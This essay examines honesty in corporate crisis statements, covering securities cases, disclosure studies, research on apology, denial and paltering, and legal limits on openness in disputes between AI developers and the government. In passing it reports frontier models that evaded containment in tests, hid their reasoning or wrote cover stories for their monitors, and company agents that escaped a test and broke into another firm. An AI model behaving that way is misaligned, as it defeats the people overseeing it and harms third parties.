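No frontier developer is known to have paid a securities penalty for what it said during a crisis. Two companies in older industries have, and in both cases the SEC could compare the company's public statement with its internal records.

BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on April 20, 2010, spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In reports to the SEC over the next two weeks, BP estimated the flow at up to 5,000 barrels a day. The SEC alleged that BP's internal data showed the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day, and that executives kept defending the lower figure in public and dismissed higher outside estimates as scaremongering. A government team later put the flow at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day, more than ten times BP's figure. BP never corrected its filings. In 2012, it agreed to pay $525 million to settle the SEC's case.

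BP had a partial excuse. The government also estimated 5,000 barrels a day in late April, and the 146,000 figure turned out to be more than twice the true flow. Nobody expected BP to know the right number in the first week, but it had evidence that the flow might be far higher and gave the public only one low figure. It could accurately have said, "We estimate 5,000 barrels a day, but some of our calculations are many times higher." BP also pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, for a misleading answer to a House subcommittee about the flow. Legislators had been deceived about the same fact as investors, but protecting them required a criminal law.

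Boeing's case concerned a half-truth. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, an internal safety review concluded that the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, was an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing began redesigning the software. In a press release that November, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It cited selected facts from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilots and maintenance, but did not mention the review or the redesign. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. Six weeks later, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said there had been no "gap" in how the company designed and certified the software, though he had seen information that raised doubts about parts of the certification.

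In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC accused them only of negligence, which is enough for some fraud claims involving the offer or sale of securities. Unlike a private investor, the SEC never has to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether "as safe as any airplane" was puffery.

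OpenAI likewise left out earlier warnings when it used the phrase "highly isolated" on July 21, but its leaders may not have understood those warnings, whereas Boeing's managers had a formal finding in front of them. If OpenAI had been listed and selling shares, the SEC could have argued that its leaders were negligent in failing to ask about them.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC's AI cases so far mostly concern companies that claimed to have AI they did not have, which regulators call "AI washing":

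- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on clients' data to choose investments, an ability it had not built.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company, had said its drive-through voice system removed the need for people to take orders. People had to step in on most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances.
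- In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, over more than $42 million he had raised from investors. He allegedly told them that AI completed over 90% of purchases without human help, when the true figure was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were doing the job by hand.

Nate was a private company, so the charges show that fraud law also applies to start-ups that are not publicly traded. The cases are less helpful for judging frontier developers, whose AI plainly works, because the doubtful claims in the 2026 disputes were about whether the company could control its AI. There is no agreed way to measure whether a test environment is "highly isolated", whereas a regulator can check a 90% automation rate by counting orders.

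### Do filings tell the public about AI risk?

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies mentioning AI in the section on risks rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. But 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, so some may have included the warning because other companies did. Keyword counts also don't measure how informative the disclosures are. The researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies' reports closely and found that many were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

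Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, ran a more demanding test by asking whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI went on to cause. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from before and after the event, and the results were:

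- In 44.5% of cases the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did so again afterwards.
- In 5.2% it disclosed the risk only afterwards.
- In 0.4% it disclosed the risk only beforehand.
- In 50% it never disclosed the risk.

The average combines very different disclosure rates. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and only 1% of incidents led a company to add specifics to its warning.

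Two AI models made by Anthropic did most of the sorting. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents, so this is probably not a serious weakness. The results depend more on how broadly a "type" of risk is defined. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of incidents without a matching disclosure falls to 42%, and if any mention of harm from AI counts as a warning, it falls to 26%. But almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so a stricter test would make companies look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic were not filing public reports during the period, so the results do not describe them directly.

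Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, so a missing disclosure is not necessarily unlawful. The Turkish publishers' losses, for example, may never have cost Alphabet anything. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face and not the harms other people bear. They suggest requiring companies to disclose both, or having public authorities make the harms expensive enough to matter to investors. California's lawsuit could make escaped agents matter more to investors, since the state is seeking penalties for them.

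Even when companies disclose risks, their warnings can become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that cybersecurity warnings once helped predict which companies would suffer breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to add such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. The paper also cites a more encouraging case, in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mine operators report things like citations and deaths, which readers can compare from year to year, whereas a statement that AI may cause harm gives them nothing to compare.

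### When employees doubt what the company says

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

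Neither company disputed in its reply that employees held these views. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

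Under *Omnicare*, a company can state an opinion without reporting that a junior lawyer disagreed. Suppose Anthropic announced, "We believe we can release our next model safely." If some sales staff doubted this but the people who ran the containment tests were satisfied, the company could leave the doubts out. But if the testers had told management that they could not contain the model, the announcement would mislead, even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. A large number of doubters matters mainly because it makes it more likely that the leaders had heard the doubts and that some came from people close to the evidence.

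Mills's report is good evidence that doubt is widespread but weaker evidence about who holds it, because she does not say how her sources divide between the two companies or how many of them ran the tests. Neither company is known to have told the public that these particular models are safe to release, and people at both have said something closer to the opposite. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits across the industry, and Altman praised the proposal.

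Investors in Anthropic are concerned more narrowly with whether it can sell its next models. The company had told them that some people inside it were concerned about catastrophic risk. A warning that many of its researchers thought its best models should stay off the market would have been different, because that bears directly on future revenue. Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as of the day it took effect, which for Anthropic was November 18. If many researchers already held that view then, a buyer could argue that the general warning was a half-truth. Anthropic could answer that it had disclosed that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives and that it might become less able to measure their alignment, and that any investor could see what this meant for future releases. Emails and test reports from before November 18 would show how much its leaders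 had heard. OpenAI's investors have no registration statement to sue over yet, so they would have to rely on whatever the company told them privately.

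## What research on crisis communication finds about candor

Researchers in public relations and psychology have studied for decades how people react to what companies say in a crisis. They mostly show volunteers an invented scandal, vary the accused party's response, and ask for ratings, usually of the company's reputation or the volunteers' willingness to buy from it.

Such ratings can rise because people believe something false. Suppose a researcher tells one group of readers that Larkfield's safeguards "held" and tells another that 40 of the 2,000 hostile requests got through. If the first group likes Larkfield better, a researcher measuring reputation will conclude that "held" was the better response. A researcher studying candor would ask both groups how many requests got through and count the correct answers. Very few researchers have done this, so most of the findings concern how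 candor helps or hurts a company and provide little evidence on whether its audience ends up well informed.

### Matching the response to the blame

The field's best-known theory is situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs. He argues that people look for someone to blame when things go wrong, and that a company's reputation suffers in proportion to the blame it receives. The theory sorts crises into three groups:

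- In a victim crisis, such as a natural disaster or a false rumor, people hardly blame the company. It can offer information and sympathy, and deny the rumor.
- In an accidental crisis, such as an equipment failure, the company can stress that it meant no harm or that the damage was limited. If it has had similar accidents before, it should apologize.
- In a preventable crisis, where managers broke rules or knowingly took a risk, the company should apologize and compensate the people it harmed.

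In slides published by the Institute for Public Relations (2013), Coombs lists information that keeps people safe as the first response to a crisis, help and sympathy as the second, and reputation management as the third.

The theory has a weakness when only the company knows how much blame it deserves. A reader who knew only that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July would probably have called the escape an accident, but might have called it preventable after learning of the earlier warnings, which OpenAI published in August. A company that kept such warnings private could respond as if the crisis were an accident, and volunteers in an experiment would probably rate that response well.

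Most earlier experiments favor apologizing. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, list six studies in which apology protected a company's image better than denial and two that found no difference. But most of the invented crises were accidents, such as a plane crash, where a company can deny very little. In some experiments, the apology also had other advantages over the denial. In one, the apologizing company offered to pay customers' medical bills, while the denial was shorter and less sympathetic, so the volunteers may have been responding to the money.

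Ma and Zhan (2016) pooled the studies based on Coombs's theory in a meta-analysis, *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*. In his reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs acknowledged that their work helped identify the theory's boundaries, including when companies have better options than the theory for deciding what to say.

### Disclosing bad news first

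Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". In 2005 Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested the tactic for companies and found that people considered a company more credible if it disclosed its own crisis than if someone else did. In 2012 An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe found that a company could simply give the facts if it disclosed the crisis first, but needed to do more to repair its reputation if others exposed it.

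Later work found limits on the benefit. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that stealing thunder worked better on people who were already attached to the brand and on people who did not realize the company was trying to persuade them. It did not change how severe they thought the crisis was. In another experiment, disclosing the problem first helped a brand accused of immoral conduct but not one with a harmful product. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may work differently across cultures, though six pairs are too few to say much about any one country.

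Lee's result about persuasion matters for companies in political disputes, because everybody knows they are arguing a case. When Anthropic volunteered on June 12 that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a skeptical official could have read the admission as a way to make the rest of the statement more believable. A company in this position may get less credit for candor than Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's results suggest.

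The credit also doesn't depend on how much the company reveals. In six experiments on confessions by people such as doctors and politicians, speakers seemed more trustworthy when they explained why they were confessing or how they had realized their mistake, even though they said nothing more about the mistake. A developer could use this finding to write a disclosure that sounds frank but reveals very little about the mistake.

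These experiments also can't show whether a company should disclose bad news that might never come out, which is when silence is most tempting. They generally compare a company that discloses bad news with one whose bad news comes out another way, so the public learns of it in both cases.

### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, came closer to that choice. They showed 200 students a videotaped interview with an accountant applying for a job. The interviewer mentioned a rumor that she had filed an incorrect tax return for a client. Some students heard her accused of incompetence, for not knowing the tax code, and others heard her accused of dishonesty, for filing the incorrect return on purpose. She then either took responsibility and apologized, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

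In a second experiment, 444 other students saw the same interviews and then read a state accountancy board ruling that found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | She apologized | She denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, no proof | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Incompetence, guilt proved | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, no proof | 3.57 | 4.45 |
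| Dishonesty, guilt proved | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When the accountant was accused of incompetence, apologizing worked better than denying it, with or without proof. When she was accused of dishonesty, denial worked better until the board found her guilty. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. A good accountant can make a mistake, so apologizing for one does her little harm and promises improvement. But most people think only a dishonest person would cheat, so admitting to it even once convinces them that she is dishonest.

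Only the explanation for the incorrect tax return differed between versions. A company therefore has a reason to describe its failure as a mistake. OpenAI conceded a lapse of competence in August when it said it could have responded earlier. It has not admitted to the dishonesty that California alleges, which is misleading the public about its testing.

Fuoli and colleagues tested whether the result holds for companies. They gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles about an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In one version the evidence was weak, and in the other a hidden camera had filmed an official taking the bribe. With weak evidence, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 if it denied the bribery and 2.44 if it apologized. With the video, the ratings were 3.16 for denial and 2.43 for apology. When the evidence was strong, students were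 about equally willing to rely on the company after either response.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the students did not consider the video conclusive. They rated the strength of the evidence at 4.84 out of 7. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that because Swedes trust their courts and see little corruption, they may have found the charge hard to believe or assumed that a guilty company would not dare lie. The students gave their ratings within minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens to a company's reputation after a year of investigations. Fuoli and colleagues warn against treating their findings as advice.

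Voters may react similarly. Kim and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which people watched a staged debate between two candidates, one of whom accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes and seemed more honest after denying the charge than after apologizing for it.

### When denial pays

Suppose a guilty company cares only about its own interests. Let G be what it gains by denying guilt instead of admitting it if the truth stays hidden, and let L be what it loses by doing so if the truth comes out. The company does better on average by denying when the probability of exposure is below the break-even probability, G / (G + L).

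The hiring scores for dishonesty give a rough example. With no proof, the accountant scores 4.45 − 3.57 = 0.88 points higher if she denies the charge than if she apologizes. With proof, she scores 4.07 − 2.82 = 1.25 points lower if she denies it. The two choices give the same average score when the probability of proof is 0.88 / (0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%. If she thinks the board has a 20% chance of finding her guilty, her average score is 4.12 if she denies the charge and 3.67 if she apologizes. At 60%, the averages are 3.47 and 3.87, so she does better to apologize.

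The 41% figure is only illustrative, because the scores come from two separate groups of students. The second group was also more willing to hire an accountant who apologized after the guilty ruling (4.07) than the first group was with no ruling (3.57), which is odd, since her apology had already admitted guilt. Using 3.57 as the apology's score in both cases raises the break-even probability to 54%, while using 4.07 lowers it to 23%.

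Ratings of the accountant's integrity had no break-even point, because denial did no worse than apology even when the board found her guilty of dishonesty. In that case, students rated her integrity at 2.72 if she had denied it and 2.63 if she had apologized. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to rate someone who lied about the same as someone who confessed, and they suggest that managers should deliberately place more trust in people who have been honest, or less in those who have lied.

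The same calculation can be done in dollars. Suppose a large customer asks Larkfield whether any of the attackers' requests got through. If Larkfield admits to the 40 failures, it will lose $30 million in contracts. If it denies them, it will lose nothing if nobody finds out and $120 million if the truth comes out. So G is $30 million, L is $90 million, and the break-even probability is 25%. If Larkfield's managers think the chance of exposure is 10%, they can expect denial to cost $12 million, compared with $30 million for admitting the failures.

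Penalties do little to deter a company that expects never to be caught. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, would lower the break-even probability of exposure only from 25% to 24.8%. Even with a $100 million fine, denial would still be cheaper at a 10% chance of exposure, with an expected cost of $22 million. But if an outside inspector raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected cost of denial would be $36 million, and honesty would be cheaper even without a fine. These results depend on the invented figures, and a listed company's possible liability to investors could be far larger than $100 million. The calculation also assumes that managers will lie whenever lying is cheaper, when many would refuse.

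### Misleading people with true statements

A company can often get the benefit of a denial without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied "paltering", the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is President Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended months earlier.

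One of their experiments measured what people believed as well as what they thought of the speaker. Eighty students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth more than $60 million for commercial development but at most $44 million for ordinary housing. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and asked whether the buyer planned a commercial development. Some buyers truthfully said yes, some lied and said they would build housing, and the rest paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

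| Buyer's answer | Students who believed the buyer planned commercial use | Average price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant. Before the students learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so a researcher who measured only trust at that point would have found no problem with paltering.

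Afterwards the researchers told the students what the buyer had really planned. On a 7-point scale, the students rated the truthful buyers' honesty at about 6, the palterers' at 3.0 and the liars' at 2.3. In terms of the break-even sum, paltering brought nearly the same gain as lying and nearly the same loss of reputation on exposure. But paltering often carries less legal risk, since laws such as Section 1001 mainly punish false statements, so a self-interested company has good reason to prefer a half-truth to a lie.

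Speakers also think better of paltering than listeners do. In another experiment, 98 pairs of people negotiated over land by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Among the buyers told to answer honestly, 20% paltered anyway. People who write a misleading statement may therefore believe it is honest because they have checked every sentence. Someone at OpenAI could have believed this of the statement in its July 21 post that its team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reviewer who knows only what the public knows, and who reports what the statement led them to believe, would be a better check than a colleague who knows the facts.

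People seem to apply a stricter standard to answers than to volunteered remarks. In one experiment, 255 people imagined selling a used car with engine trouble. Those who misled the buyer with true statements (paltering) rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked directly about the engine, and 3.4 if the buyer had not. If readers apply the same standard, they will judge an evasive reply to a subpoena or a senator's question more harshly than the same words in a blog post.

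Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. This figure needs more caution than the paper's other results. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Three of her collaborators say she was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, according to Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49*.

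### What lawyers advise

In 1995 Kathy Fitzpatrick and Maureen Rubin contrasted public-relations advisers, who tend to recommend disclosing a problem quickly and fully in a crisis, with lawyers, who tend to recommend saying as little as possible. Litigators are trying to persuade a future judge and jury, while public-relations advisers are trying to persuade the customers and reporters who are angry now.

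Lawyers still worry about openness. ACC Docket's *How to Balance Legal and Communication Advice in a Crisis*, published for in-house lawyers, describes lawyers who feared that communications staff would disclose something that led to a lawsuit. Almost all of them also wanted certainty before the company spoke, which is rarely possible in the first days of a crisis. A handbook from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *Chapter XI*, advises companies to assemble a team in advance, partly to avoid "ongoing disclosures" that complicate the legal response and keep bad news in public view. This advice could discourage a frontier developer from issuing corrections as it learns more, which readers need when the first account was incomplete.

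Kim and Wertz (2013), in *Predictors of organizations' crisis communication approaches*, surveyed 262 crisis managers from the directory of an American public-relations association. Corporations reported limiting disclosure more than nonprofits or government bodies did, and organizations with over 500 employees reported somewhat less openness than smaller ones. Managers reported fuller disclosure where the organization had prepared for crises, where the public-relations department had more influence, and where leaders saw a crisis as an opportunity.

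The survey is weak evidence of what companies actually do. Fewer than 15% of the people invited took part, and public-relations managers have an obvious reason to say that their own influence makes a company more open. Its most useful finding may be that answers about whether an organization "tries to be candid" did not go together with answers about whether it had an open information policy. This result, which Kim and Wertz got using questions borrowed from Fitzpatrick and Rubin's work, suggests that a company can publish a great deal without being candid.

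Saying nothing also damages trust. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an accused person neither confirmed nor denied the charge. Like an apology, this response left a suspicion of dishonesty unanswered, and like a denial, it offered no promise to improve after a mistake. Lawyers may still be right to advise silence if a lawsuit would do more harm than the lost trust. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, notes that fear of legal consequences can lead companies to hesitate or stay silent even though governments encourage voluntary reporting.

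### Applying the findings to AI developers

Hardly any of this research concerns AI companies. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test how people respond to a frontier developer's statements during a dispute with a government. The volunteers in older experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, who read about a stranger or an invented company and had nothing at stake. A Pentagon official or a large customer, by contrast, deals with the same developer for years, can ask follow-up questions and may have staff to check the answers. Many members of the public already had opinions about Anthropic or the Trump administration before they read either side's account.

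The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that true statements can mislead as effectively as lies. This effect depends on how people ordinarily interpret an answer, and customers and legislators usually know less about a developer's models than the students knew about the land they were selling. Writers' tendency to excuse their own half-truths probably applies too, because a company's staff have more reason to think well of their employer than volunteers have to defend their role in an experiment.

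The advantage of denial is harder to apply to AI developers, because a company's chance of being found out varies widely between facts. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and reported it to law enforcement by the time OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Denial would have been very risky, so even a selfish company had good reason to come forward. However, nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the message board that its staff had seen in May. Companies are most tempted to stay quiet about facts that no outsider is investigating, which include most internal test results.

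Researchers could test some of this with existing statements by giving one group of legislative staff Anthropic's June 12 statement on Fable 5 and another group the June 30 one. They could then ask both groups whether the model had produced exploit code and whether other models could do the same. Comparing the answers would show how much the first statement's omission changed what readers believed, which reputation ratings cannot show.

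## What limits candor: secrecy, litigation, retaliation and speech rights

The people in these experiments could say whatever they liked, but a frontier developer in a dispute often can't. Its contract may be classified, its lawyers may expect a lawsuit, and officials may punish it for complaining. Each of these can be a good reason to leave a fact out, but usually not to mislead, because a company that can't disclose a fact can still make a narrower claim, say that it is withholding something, or decline to comment.

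The company in *Basic* had denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court reasoned that a need for secrecy may affect whether a company has to speak, but not whether a false denial is material.

### Secrecy

OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing its full Pentagon contract. That explains the missing clauses, but not why the company wrote that mass surveillance "cannot happen". OpenAI could have written, "The clauses we are allowed to publish do not rule this out."

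Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain label shows how much a company can reveal about a contract without publishing it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's February statement had left this unclear. The order also says that Anthropic could not technically enforce the prohibition or see how the Pentagon used its models. The version of Claude for national security users scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring system couldn't block anything. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that Anthropic's classified models had reduced safeguards, and legislators comparing the two companies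 in February would have wanted to know about these limits.

Sometimes the law forbids a company to describe a government order even in general terms. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish the exact number of national security demands it received for users' data, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in 2023. But a 2015 law lets companies report the number of these demands in ranges, such as 0 to 499. A similar rule could let AI developers report how many government orders they are under without describing any of them.

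When the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic could not publish reasons that officials hadn't given it. But that afternoon, before the department's letter, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. The letter's secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic left out this request.

The government has also kept its testing rules secret. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A developer may have to keep the details confidential, but if it announces that its model "passed government testing", it should add that the public cannot see the tests or the criteria for passing.

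Unpatched flaws are the best reason for silence, because publishing the details would help attackers, but the reason is usually temporary. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If Larkfield discovers a new way past its filter, it can write, "We know of a technique that defeats our filter and will describe it once we have fixed the flaw," but it can't honestly deny knowing of one.

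### Litigation

Under the federal rules of evidence, an opponent can generally use a company's own statements against it, including internal ones. In the supply-chain case, a Pentagon declaration cited the leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that politics was the real cause of the dispute. The memo leaked only after the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials had known about it when they acted, but Anthropic still had to deal with it in court. A chief executive who has had this experience will probably write less frankly to employees.

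The rules of evidence give some protection. If Larkfield repairs its filter on Sunday, a customer who sues generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was careless, but she can use a post in which Larkfield calls the old filter badly designed. So a lawyer may reasonably remove "badly designed" from a draft, but has less reason to remove the fact that 40 requests got through, since the log will probably come out in the lawsuit anyway.

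Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts. Larkfield can refuse to hand over its lawyer's analysis of the 40 failures, but it can't make the log secret by sending it to the lawyer. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit.

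Lawsuits also force people to defend claims they could leave vague in public. On March 17 the Pentagon's Emil Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael omitted the claim from his next declaration a week later, and government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

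### The supply-chain risk case

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The law allowed Hegseth to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive national security systems, but not to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Government lawyers later described the designation's legal effect in roughly these narrower terms. By then, Hegseth's announcement had seriously misled defense contractors and business customers about what the law required. Contractors had begun reviewing whether to drop Claude, and more than 100 business customers had written to Anthropic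 in alarm.

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic's risk had grown from a "potentially manageable" business negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat", partly because the company was dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic saw this reasoning only after it sued. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

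Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin heard the challenge to the designation under the older law, Section 3252. On March 26 she blocked that designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, until she could decide the case. She wrote that punishing Anthropic for bringing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying from Anthropic.

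In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin applied a three-part test. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance, and nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the contract dispute became public. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything but rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers.

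The other challenge went to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit because Congress gave that court sole authority over designations under a 2018 procurement security law. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one.

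| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
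| What happened to the designation? | She set it aside | It stands |

The two courts were interpreting different laws, and Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law before her. The courts disagree about motive. The government's best argument is that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, although the company had campaigned for AI safety for years. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) agrees that punishing a company for refusing to participate is not automatically punishing speech. But it calls Trump's and Hegseth's insults "essentially admissions" that Anthropic's views were part of the problem.

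Lin's position is stronger. The appeals court contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for AI regulation, but the speech Michael objected to in his memo was the company's public discussion of the contract dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, which Lin allowed, but a poor reason to ban Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security.

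The appeals court's ruling could discourage openness even if the court was right about motive. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that the 2018 law was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about transparent license terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A vendor that writes its limits into a contract gives the Pentagon evidence for a designation, while one that quietly trains the same limits into its model may escape notice until the model refuses an order.

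### The Pentagon's position since, and the price of candor

A week after Lin's final ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This was true because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. But the quoted statement did not mention that Lin had just set aside the other designation, so a contractor could easily have concluded that her ruling had changed nothing.

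On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still pending in November. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

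Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Losses this large can make silence cheaper than speaking out, even when retaliation is unlikely. Suppose Larkfield could gain $5 million in goodwill by publicly explaining why a Pentagon demand is unsafe, and a designation would cost it $2 billion. If speaking out raises the chance of a designation by more than 0.25 percentage points, Larkfield is financially better off keeping quiet. A court victory would reduce the loss, but Lin's first order took four weeks, and some customers would not wait that long.

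The evidence that companies have gone quiet is mixed. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate, and trade groups said their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions from people who wanted Anthropic to win. The government answered that Anthropic "continues to speak freely", and Lin replied that her injunction had been protecting it. OpenAI also complained openly in June that government reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

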